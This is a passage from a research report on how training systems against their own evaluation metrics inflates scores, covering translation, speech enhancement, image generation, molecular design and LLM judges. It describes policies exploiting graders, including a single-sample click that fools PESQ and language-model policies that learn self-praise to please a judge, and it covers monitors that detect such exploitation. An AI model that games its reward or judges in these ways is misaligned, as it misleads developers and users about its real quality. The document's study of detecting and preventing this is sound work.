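Each filter scored highest on its own metric (in bold). But nearly all the scores beat random selection, including chrF for two of the three filters, so filtering probably did improve the translations. It's much harder to say which filter was best. The examples CometKiwi selected gave the highest COMET score, but COMET is closely related to CometKiwi. They also gave the highest chrF score, which is better evidence because chrF isn't trained on human ratings.

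Reinforcement learning may fall between these two cases. Like filtering, it changes the model's weights, but it also repeatedly searches for high-scoring outputs, so the mild result for filtering may not apply to Tencent's reward.

### The contest in 2026

For the next contest, WMT26, the organisers changed the parts of the process that had favoured metric-trained systems. WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate every entry except obviously broken ones, so AutoRank would no longer filter entries. The organisers also said they would not release preliminary automatic results, so developers could no longer publicise a metric-based first place before the annotators had finished.

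The organisers have since presented their findings in Budapest under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper by one of the participating teams, counts 102,060 annotations of 48 systems in the published data. In 2025, the 14 language pairs with ESA scores had about 106,000 annotations, so the organisers seem to have spread a similar amount of work over more languages.

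WMT recommended that teams build on the previous year's open systems, including Hunyuan, and offered a tutorial for it. This may have increased one source of interference, because a system built this way could inherit patterns that XCOMET had rewarded, even if the team never used the metric itself.

XCOMET has also become a weaker guide to translation quality. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces results from WMT26's comparison of metrics, which averages agreement with human scores for individual passages and for whole systems. XCOMET-XXL, the metric in Hunyuan-MT's reward, got 0.681, below chrF at 0.746. The best official entry, the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 0.830. XCOMET may have done poorly because many translation systems have now optimised for metrics like it, which would weaken its link with quality. The longer passages in recent contests may also have contributed, since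 researchers have mostly validated learned metrics on single sentences.

Tencent itself has moved to LLM judges. Its main metric is now TransRubric, which averages the scores of two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, and it reports a second score from GPT-OSS-120B with a GEMBA prompt. On both scores, Tencent's largest new model led all the systems that answer without step-by-step reasoning, so its lead doesn't depend on TransRubric alone. Among the models that reason first, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first on TransRubric with 94.1, 2 points ahead of the next model, but fourth on the GPT-OSS-120B score. Half of its TransRubric score came from its own grading of its translations.

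## Speech enhancement and image generation

Researchers in speech enhancement and image generation also train systems on the metrics used to rank them, and some have then asked people to listen to or look at the outputs. Almost anyone can hear a screech in a recording or see an extra arm in a picture, whereas checking medical advice or a translation takes expertise.

### A formula for speech quality

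Speech enhancement means removing noise, echo and other damage from recorded speech. Researchers usually add noise to clean recordings, have a system restore them, and compare the results with the clean originals. A standard test set, VoiceBank-DEMAND, has 824 recordings. The usual metric is PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a fixed formula from 2001 for judging telephone systems. It has four steps:

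1. Match the loudness and timing of the processed recording to those of the clean one.
2. Convert both into a rough model of what the ear picks up.
3. Add up the differences across frequencies and over time.
4. Convert the total into a score from 1 to 5, which predicts the average rating listeners would give.

The International Telecommunication Union replaced its speech quality metric, PESQ, with POLQA in 2011. It deleted the PESQ standard in January 2024, according to its catalogue entry for *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001). Speech researchers still use PESQ to rank systems.

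Researchers also train models on the metric. The original formula can't be used for this directly, but programmers have written a close, differentiable copy, so a computer can work out how a small change to any part of the output would change the score. Training then uses this information to adjust the model, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

### A model trained only on PESQ

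To show how badly training on the grader could go wrong, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) at the University of Hamburg trained the same network in different ways in *The PESQetarian*. One copy learned to minimise its squared error against the clean waveform. Another, the "PESQetarian", learned only to maximise the differentiable version of PESQ.

| Measure | Noisy input | Trained on squared error | Trained on PESQ |
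|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| POLQA | 3.11 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| DNSMOS, a neural network that predicts human ratings | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| SI-SDR, the ratio of speech to distortion | 8.4 dB | 18.8 dB | −19.8 dB |
| ESTOI, a measure of intelligibility | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Errors by a speech recogniser | 8.3% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have been a record. On the same test, *Investigating Training Objectives for Generative Speech Enhancement* (Richter, de Oliveira and Gerkmann, 2024) lists 3.56 for SEMamba, a leading system, and 3.13 for the older MetricGAN+. Both systems also used PESQ in training.

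Ten audio experts rated ten recordings processed by each model, without knowing which model had produced which recording. They scored the PESQetarian lowest, below the untreated noisy recordings, probably because it added high-pitched artefacts. The model mostly preserved the words, since intelligibility rose and the recogniser's error rate hardly changed.

The researchers rewarded a third copy for both high PESQ and heavy distortion, and it put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then tested the click without any model by changing only the first sample of each noisy recording to 666, far outside the normal range. The average PESQ score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have placed fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

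The click works because PESQ estimates loudness from the total power of the recording. One enormous sample dominates that total, so PESQ sets the level of everything else wrongly and greatly underestimates the noise. The click itself is left out of the comparison because the next step multiplies the first sample by zero. De Oliveira and colleagues found that a more robust loudness estimate prevents this and still gives scores that correlate at 0.973 with ordinary PESQ. The change doesn't stop the PESQetarian, which exploits other weaknesses.

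They also edited six noisy recordings directly, adjusting every sample to raise the differentiable PESQ score. That score rose by 2.51 points, while official PESQ rose by 1.85 and POLQA fell by 0.73. About a quarter of the gain was therefore specific to the differentiable implementation of PESQ.

### PESQ as one goal among several

Developers rarely train on PESQ alone. Most add a small PESQ term to an ordinary error measure, and the error measure limits how far the output can drift from the clean speech. Richter and colleagues did this with a diffusion-based system and varied the weight on PESQ. They reported better perceptual quality, but measured it only with metrics.

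De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues later tested three of these models with listeners in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (September 2026). Twelve audio experts compared pairs of recordings in a soundproofed booth and chose the better-sounding one. Each expert judged 48 pairs, plus eight for practice or to check their attention. The recordings came from VoiceBank-DEMAND, whose training set the models were trained on, and from EARS-WHAM, a harder collection the models had not been trained on.

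| Measure | No PESQ term | Medium weight (0.0005) | High weight (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ, familiar data | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| POLQA, familiar data | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
| SI-SDR, familiar data | 19.4 dB | 13.2 dB | 7.7 dB |
| PESQ, new data | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.32 |
| POLQA, new data | 2.98 | 3.13 | 2.77 |
| DistillMOS, another predictor of human ratings, new data | 4.16 | 4.11 | 3.79 |
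| **Listeners' preference, both sets** | **0.534** | **0.371** | **0.095** |

The last row comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that listeners prefer A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of A's and B's strengths. Listeners would therefore choose the model without PESQ over the medium-weight one about 59% of the time and over the high-weight one about 85% of the time.

On familiar data (VoiceBank-DEMAND), listeners liked the model with a medium PESQ weight about as much as the one without PESQ. The medium weight did some harm on new data (EARS-WHAM), where the win rate of the model without PESQ rose by about 15 percentage points. The high weight clearly did harm.

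SEMamba showed the same pattern. It trains on PESQ indirectly, through a second network that learns to predict PESQ scores. The researchers retrained it with and without this predictor, and listeners preferred the version without it (p = 0.030). The predictor raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42 on familiar data but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on new data, perhaps because the predictor had learned only from the familiar recordings.

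These results suggest that the PESQetarian is an extreme case. Other training goals prevent the screeching but leave a modest loss of quality that is easier to overlook. POLQA, for example, rated the medium weight best on both sets. It is PESQ's successor and works similarly, so it may share some of PESQ's errors.

A popular evaluation script could also hide the problem. It reports PESQ alongside three composite scores, and De Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounts for 59% of the variation in the score for the speech signal, 69% for the background and 91% for overall quality. A system trained on PESQ can therefore appear to improve on four measures when most of the improvement comes from one.

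Twelve listeners and two systems are a small sample. The experts also didn't hear output from the lowest weight that Richter and colleagues had tried, 0.00025, which achieved about two-thirds of the highest weight's PESQ gain with much less distortion. A weight that small might be harmless, or even help.

### Combining speech metrics

Listeners have preferred some systems trained on metrics. In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train UniSE, a speech enhancement model that generates audio as a sequence of tokens. They trained separate versions on DNSMOS, UTMOS (another neural predictor of human ratings) and the accuracy of a speech recogniser, and a fourth version on the sum of all three.

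Twenty-one people each compared ten pairs of recordings. The version trained on all three rewards beat the original model in 71% of their comparisons, while the version trained only on DNSMOS won about a third and ranked last overall. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), a similar study, also reported an implausible jump in DNSMOS from training on that score alone.

The 210 comparisons covered ten pairings of systems, or about 21 per pairing, so the percentages are rough. The combined reward beat speech-recognition accuracy alone in only 52.5% of their comparisons, which is weak evidence that all three parts of the reward were necessary.

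Human listeners did not check the largest gains, because they heard only UniSE. On a test of speech from speakerphones, a second model, GenSE, raised its score from 2.96 to 4.36 on a personalised version of DNSMOS. Berdoz and colleagues present this as generalisation to a metric outside the reward, but the personalised and standard versions of DNSMOS are closely related.

### Preference scorers for images

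A generated image has no clean original to compare it with, so developers often use preference scorers, which are reward models trained on people's choices between pictures. PickScore was trained on about 500,000 comparisons from a public website, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026). HPSv2, a version of the Human Preference Score, was trained on about 434,000 images arranged in pairs.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that PickScore's training data includes many sexual or otherwise explicit prompts, so training a generator on PickScore may make it produce such images even when nobody asked for them.

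In January 2026, Hong, Kao and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards, including HPS and two that checked the picture against the prompt (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*). Those two were GDino, an object detector, and ORM, a fine-tuned model that judges whether the picture matches the text.

| Reward | What rose | What fell |
|---|---|---|
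| HPS | HPS and a separate aesthetic score | Correct composition and agreement with the prompt |
| GDino or ORM | The score used as the reward | HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, an image-quality score |

None of the rewards consistently raised PickScore or the two other held-out scores. The PickScore result is notable because PickScore, like HPS, predicts human preferences.

The pictures had visible faults. Training on the HPS reward produced oversaturated colours, while training on GDino or ORM produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Under every reward, including the combination of HPS and GDino, the generator drew bent tennis rackets, duplicate limbs and merged bodies, such as a person with a bear's head.

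To see why the rewards allowed this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such a fault. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of the pairs, barely better than chance. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Combining these scorers does little to fix a fault that neither detects.

### A reward for images without defects

ArtifactReward, the researchers' remedy, is a vision-language model prompted to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability it assigns to the answer "no". The researchers refined the prompt automatically using about 200 example pictures. The model scored 80% on the 202 pairs, and they added it to the existing rewards.

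GPT-4o then graded the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. The overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%.

| Generator | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
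| 7B, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

Training with HPS alone improved the small generator on every measure, so it did more than teach the generator to exploit the grader. The larger generator's pictures became more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt, and its overall score fell. ArtifactReward improved realism at both sizes but made the pictures somewhat less attractive, perhaps partly because the colours were less exaggerated. However, no people voted on the trained generators' pictures, and ArtifactReward is also a learned grader that a generator might eventually exploit.

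### A veto for known tricks

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) does report human votes. The team worked with FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters. Most of them work at Arena Intelligence, which runs an image leaderboard that works like Chatbot Arena. They trained a preference scorer on about 5 million votes from the image leaderboard and combined it with two checklists, one for whether the picture contained what the prompt requested and one for whether it contained unwanted additions.

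Two tricks recurred in the 205 failures examined after a first round of training. The generator added garbled text, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for another style. In a second run, a vision-language model checked each picture for these tricks. If it found either one, the preference reward for that picture was capped at zero. For example, a standardised reward of +1.5 would become zero, while −0.4 would not change.

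The veto gave no bonus for avoiding a fault, so the generator couldn't raise its reward just by satisfying the detector. In comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the generator trained with the veto beat the original 63.5% of the time, compared with only 52.6% when the researchers instead added the detector's verdict to the reward.

Voters on the leaderboard then compared two of the trained versions with other companies' models:

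| Version of FLUX.2-dev | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1132.8 |
| Preference scorer and checklists, no veto | 1190.3 |
| Average of the weights from the runs with and without the veto | 1202.1 |

On the usual Elo scale, the full gain of 69 points means people would prefer the final version to the original about 60% of the time. This is good evidence that training on graders improved the pictures for these voters, although their tastes also shaped the preference scorer.

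The votes provide much less evidence about the veto. Most of the gain came before it, and the last 12 points are within the margin of error of about 13. People didn't vote on the run with the veto by itself, and in Gemini's judgments it was level with the run without one.

### How much optimisation is too much?

Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2-dev on preference scorers alone. The best checkpoint trained on their own scorer beat the original model in 50.7% of Gemini's comparisons, and the best one trained on PickScore won only 46.1%. As training continued, the images followed their prompts less closely, even though the rewards kept rising. In the Janus-Pro experiment, the metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps of training on HPS.

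Training with a better scorer improves the generator more. When Ban and colleagues trained their preference scorer on 10,000 votes and used it alongside the checklists, the generator won 53.7% of comparisons with the original. With a scorer trained on the full set of votes, it won 64.2%. In *HPSv3++* (2026), twelve annotators compared two generators that differed only in the preference scorer used to train them. They preferred pictures from the one trained with the newer scorer 77.5% of the time.

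No single training weight is safe for every metric. Of the three PESQ weights that listeners compared, zero was the best, but developers relying on PESQ or POLQA scores would not have chosen it. In contrast, people preferred the speech and image systems trained on a suitable combination of rewards to the originals.

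## Measuring how much of a gain is specific to the grader

Listeners and voters could tell which speech and image systems had really improved, but few teams can collect human judgments on every checkpoint. A team can more easily estimate how much of a gain is specific to the first grader by using a second grader to score the model before and after training.

### Two graders, before and after

The basic design needs four average scores. The developer runs the starting model and the trained policy on the same new prompts, then has the training grader and a held-out grader score both sets of answers. With T for the training grader's average and H for the held-out grader's, the evaluator-specific gain is:

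(T after − T before) − (H after − H before)

These scores are invented, for a medical policy tested on 200 prompts:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grader | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Held-out grader | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The gains differ by 0.08, so 40% of the rise under the training grader is evaluator-specific.

The gap between the graders' scores is 0.18 after training, but 0.10 of it existed before training because the training grader is more lenient. Someone who saw only the trained policy's scores could wrongly attribute the whole gap to training. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 0.08. If a grader adds the same amount to every answer's score, the subtraction removes that amount because it is present both before and after training.

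Other kinds of leniency don't cancel. Suppose a grader passes every criterion an answer meets and a fifth of those it doesn't. An answer that deserves 0.35 then gets 0.48, and one that deserves 0.47 gets 0.576, so a real gain of 0.12 shrinks to 0.096. The comparison understates the inflation if the training grader is lenient in this way, and overstates it if the held-out grader is.

The developer can correct for this by putting both graders on a common scale. One way is to have both graders score several other models, none trained against either grader, and fit a line through the models' average scores. If a difference of 0.12 under the held-out grader usually corresponds to 0.096 under the training grader, an ordinary improvement would leave about 0.10 of the policy's 0.20 gain unexplained. This also works when the graders use different units, such as a rubric score and a rating from 1 to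 10. Dividing each grader's scores by their standard deviation is simpler, but noise increases the standard deviation, so gains measured by a noisy grader look too small.

The result also needs a margin of error, which the developer can estimate by calculating the difference between the two gains separately for each prompt. If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their mean is 0.3/√200, or about 0.02, so a mean difference of 0.08 is unlikely to be chance. This standard error accounts only for the choice of prompts, and a model from another training run might exploit the grader more or less.

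### Errors that both graders share

Suppose physicians also score the two sets of answers, and their average rises from 0.33 to 0.38. The training grader's gain of 0.20 then consists of a real gain of 0.05, shared grader error of 0.07, and an evaluator-specific part of 0.08. Without the physicians' scores, the developer would have concluded that the policy improved by 0.12.

To measure how much of a gain is specific to the grader, the developer needs human ratings or an outcome that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a laboratory measurement or a program's check of a word limit. Adding more graders of the same kind isn't enough.

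Wang and colleagues added a bonus for self-praise to the reward and trained one of their policies on instruction-following prompts. They tested it on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, and on IFBench, where a program checks whether the answer followed the instructions.

| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.3 | 31.7 |
| Trained without the bonus | 8.5 | 33.3 |
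| Trained with the bonus | 10.5 | 23.7 |

A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have preferred the policy that learned to praise itself. The researchers suspect that some habits their policies learned happen to suit the Arena-Hard judge.

### Control scorers in molecular design

Chemists who use AI to design drugs can easily make held-out graders. A generator proposes molecules, and a classifier estimates the probability that each one is active against a chosen biological target. Because laboratories can't make and test every candidate, the classifier often supplies both the reward and the reported result.

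Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, split the data on known molecules into two halves with the same share of active ones. They then trained three classifiers of the same type:

| Classifier | Training data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | First half | Supplies the reward |
| Model control | First half, with a different random seed | Scoring only |
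| Data control | Second half | Scoring only |

The generators produced molecules with high optimisation scores but lower control scores, even though all three classifiers had learned the same target from the same kind of data. If a score drops under the model control, the generator has exploited quirks in how the optimisation classifier was fitted. A further drop under the data control suggests that it has also exploited quirks in the first half of the data. A team with its own preference data could do the same with reward models for text, which would require two extra training runs.

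*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022) attributes the gap between different classifiers' scores for generated molecules to the classifiers rather than the generators. The classifiers' scores already differed on the original data by enough to explain the gap. When their scores on that data were similar, molecules from three generation algorithms scored about the same under all the classifiers.

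A developer who reported the optimisation score would have overstated the result either way. But the finding suggests a check before training, which is to measure how much lower the held-out grader scores the ordinary outputs that the training grader rates highest. A policy that only produces more outputs like these will show the same shortfall, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. A larger shortfall suggests that the policy has found new errors in the training grader.

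Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, divide the overstatement into two biases. Reuse bias arises because the same limited sample serves for both training and evaluation. Misspecification bias arises because the predictor can't represent the true property exactly. In simplified form, with g as the predictor, g∞ as the predictor that the same method would learn from unlimited data, and Q as the true value, the error for one molecule is:

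g − Q = (g − g∞) + (g∞ − Q)

Averaged over the generated molecules, the first bracket is the reuse bias and the second is the misspecification bias. Suppose the molecules score an average of 0.90 under the optimisation classifier and 0.60 under the data control, while laboratory tests find that 40% are active. Reuse bias accounts for roughly 0.30 of the overstatement and misspecification for roughly 0.20. A classifier of the same type trained on fresh data reveals only the reuse bias, because it will tend to have the same blind spots as the original.

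Subramanian, Greenman and colleagues think both biases affected their work in *Automated patent extraction powers generative modeling in focused chemical spaces* (2023). They wanted molecules with a low optical gap, which absorb light of longer wavelengths. Calculating the gap from quantum mechanics is slow, so they rewarded a generator using a neural network's prediction of the gap. The network's typical error on ordinary test molecules was 0.38 electronvolts, but the generator settled on molecules that scored well and were physically unrealistic. In another task, the reward was similarity to the cancer drug erlotinib, which a computer can calculate exactly, and the same type of generator improved clearly.

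### Predicting an undistorted score

The before-and-after design fails if nobody has the "before" model, as with Tencent's entry at WMT25. Pombal and colleagues designed MINTADJUST, their correction for metric interference, partly for such cases. It has four steps:

1. Take translations from one or more systems that didn't use the affected metric, here COMET.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with several other metrics.
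3. Train a model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many small decision trees.
4. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and replace each COMET score with the prediction.

Suppose COMET gives a system 88.4, but normally gives 87.6 to translations with the same scores on the other metrics. MINTADJUST reports 87.6, and the remaining 0.8 is an estimate of how much of the score is specific to COMET. The method needs no human ratings.

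The researchers tested it on the version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its translations at WMT24. They compared each method's rankings with the human rankings using soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for confidence. For each pair of systems, this measure compares the p-value for one system's lead under the metric with the p-value from human scores. If these are 0.40 and 0.03, they differ by 0.37 and the pair scores 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. The table shows averages over 11 language pairs.

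| Method | All pairs that include Tower-v2 | Tower-v2 against the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| AutoRank | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The adjustment improved on COMET by only 0.0001 over all pairs. It helped slightly more against the strongest systems (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and was more consistent across languages.

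Using only metrics that compare the translation with a reference raised the accuracy over all pairs to 0.851, and training on every other available system as well raised it to 0.866. The 0.866 result was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so some of its lead is probably luck. With only word- and character-overlap metrics, accuracy fell to 0.607.

MINTADJUST also inherits any errors that the other metrics share with COMET. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that its inputs are distorted too, but hope that a varied set of metrics will dilute the bias. The adjustment will also remove any real improvement that only COMET can detect.

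### The policy's own probabilities

The rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues used three expensive judges to check each checkpoint. Their cheaper warning signal, the self-internalization gap, needs no judge. It measures how differently the policy writes when it can see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers with the rubric in view.
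3. Calculate the same average without the rubric.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if given the rubric. With its sign flipped, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's distributions with and without the rubric.

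In each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise early and then level off tend to correlate highly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's own score peaked at or near the last checkpoint.

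A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing. In the medical runs with the weak judge, this rule would have picked these checkpoints:

| Policy size | Step with the best panel score | Step chosen by the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 400 | 325 |

On a 100-point scale, the chosen checkpoints were at most 0.13 points below the best panel score. Choosing by the training judge's score would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. Stopping at the right time therefore helped only modestly, and it couldn't undo what the policy had already learned from false credits.

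The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two weak-judge runs and found that those answers stayed good. In medicine, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. The untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score that training achieved without it. Longer answers don't explain the narrowing gap either, since answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

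The signal shows whether the policy is still learning to follow the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. The method also requires the policy's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get, and it doesn't estimate by how many points a benchmark score is inflated.

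### Searching the training logs

Wang and colleagues tried to find when a policy begins to exploit its judge. Because they had added the bias themselves, they could track the score with and without the bonus. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus had passed a threshold and the rewarded habit appeared in a large enough share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

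They then built an AI agent to find that step from the training logs. They gave it the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus or the score without it. The agent compared early and late answers to identify a possible shortcut, measured how often the shortcut appeared at different steps, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

The simpler monitors in the table used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus, to read three answers, along with the policy's written reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Claude Code is a general coding agent. The errors cover only the runs in which the detector raised an alarm.

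| Detector | Exploited runs detected | Total error in steps | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 | $1.56 |
| Simple monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 | $0.003 |
| Simple monitor that also saw the scores | 3 of 6 | 300 | $0.003 |

The specialised agent was off by 20 steps per run on average, and most of that error came from one run in which the habit spread gradually. Comparing steps probably worked better than judging them separately because a shortcut can look innocent in a single answer. For example, a closing line that invites the patient to "feel free" to ask more seems merely polite until nearly every answer has one.

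The agent's explanations were less reliable than its dates. In the "feel free" run, its date was only five steps early, but it described the main problem as growing length, even though it cited the phrase as evidence. A developer who acted on that description might have added a length penalty and left the judge's real bias in place.

All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The injected biases, such as a bonus for certain words, also leave obvious traces, while the near misses in the Scale AI study, where an answer meets half of a criterion, would be harder to spot. Like the self-internalization gap, this method can show when to distrust a score but not how much to lower it.

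### A gain under another company's judge

These checks sometimes support the original result. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) improved an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Without changing the model's weights, they used an optimiser called GEPA, in which a language model examined the agent's work and the judges' comments, then rewrote the agent's instructions.

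The agent, the optimiser's model and the judges all came from OpenAI. To check whether this shared origin biased the scores, the researchers rescored 12 test tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gain from the new instructions was 0.129 with Claude as the judge and 0.069 with the original judges, so the evaluator-specific gain was −0.06.

Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain was really larger under Claude. In the full test of 500 tasks, the change in score varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The standard error for 12 tasks would therefore be about 0.09, which is more than the gain under the original judges. The result is still mildly reassuring, because a large family bias would probably have made the gain smaller under Claude. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. Claude agreed with these labels on 91%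 of decisions about relevance, compared with 78% for the OpenAI judge, and each judge agreed with the labels on 80% of decisions about factual support.

The full test is stronger evidence that the instructions helped on new topics, because it shared no topics with the 24 tasks used to write the instructions or the 24 used to choose among them. The score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and two repeats of the whole process gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112. However, OpenAI models judged all these tasks.

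The gain had looked much larger, at 0.202, on the 24 tasks used to choose the winning instructions. Memorisation does not seem to explain the difference. Nearly half of the winning instructions consisted of training questions and their answers, but the gain on those questions was only 0.090. Lumer and colleagues conclude that most of the difference came from picking the best of seven candidates on a small, noisy test, as in the optimizer's curse. A developer who compared the 0.202 with another judge's gain on new tasks would have mistaken this selection effect for an evaluator-specific gain, so both graders must score the same outputs.

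The useful instructions were also ones a careful editor might recommend, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it. A version without the memorised answers kept 57% of the gain on 100 tasks, though that smaller gain could be due to chance. Trying seven sets of instructions is a far weaker search than reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable the same judges would be as a training reward.

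### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, tested reward models by training language models on their choices and asking people to judge the results. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each picked preferred and rejected answers, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the Llama models.

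| Reward model | Arena score of the trained copy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| *None (original Llama)* | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four reward models produced clear improvements, and a fifth probably did. The other four made no detectable difference. The best copy's lead of 38 points means people would prefer it to the original about 55% of the time. It closed three-quarters of the distance to Llama's 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 1228.

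These votes are good evidence that training on a grader can produce gains people notice. They don't show how much each reward model overstated the gain, because that would require the reward model's own scores for the trained copy. The training was also mild, with a single round on answers the original model had written, so the policies had little opportunity to find errors in the reward models.

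The size of the reward model predicted the outcome poorly, since the largest one, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest score. Frick and colleagues also compared the votes with each reward model's results on 16,038 earlier human preferences. Accuracy on individual pairs of answers predicted the outcome best. The ability to rank whole models in the right order, which a benchmark's judge must have, had almost no correlation with the outcome.

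A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Nine reward models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the researchers plausibly argue that a policy can exploit any kind of prompt the grader judges badly, even if the grader judges other kinds well.

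## Keeping the grader and the training signal apart

Comparing two graders reveals inflation only after training. Preventing it requires limiting what the policy can learn from the benchmark's grader, and benchmark makers have the most control over that.

### Secret graders

A benchmark maker can publish the task but keep the grader's identity, prompt and rubrics secret. Developers then submit answers and get back a score. The grader is easier to hide than the questions, because a system has to be given the questions to answer them, and the company running the system can log them. But if the grader is a commercial model, its provider receives the rubrics with every call and may have its own models on the leaderboard.

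Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), a paper mostly from Stanford, analyse secrecy as a game between an evaluator and a developer:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer trains a model, knowing the rule but not the result of any random draw.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society, including ones the evaluator doesn't know about.

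If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that, however the evaluator chooses the set, there are cases where the resulting model is worse for society than the best possible one. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private collection, the developer does best by training for all the tasks it thinks the collection might contain. The loss to society is then at most 4 × B × D. B is the most that any task's score can differ between models, and D is the distance between the developer's expectations and society's priorities, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

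This guarantee adds information only if D is below a quarter, because the loss can never exceed B anyway. For D to be that low, the developer must already have a good idea of what matters.

A score from one task is also very noisy. Drawing k tasks per round divides the variance by about k but reveals k tasks each time. If there are N possible tasks, the bound after t rounds becomes 4 × B × kt / (kt + N). With 400 possible tasks and 10 revealed each week, the bound no longer guarantees anything after about three months.

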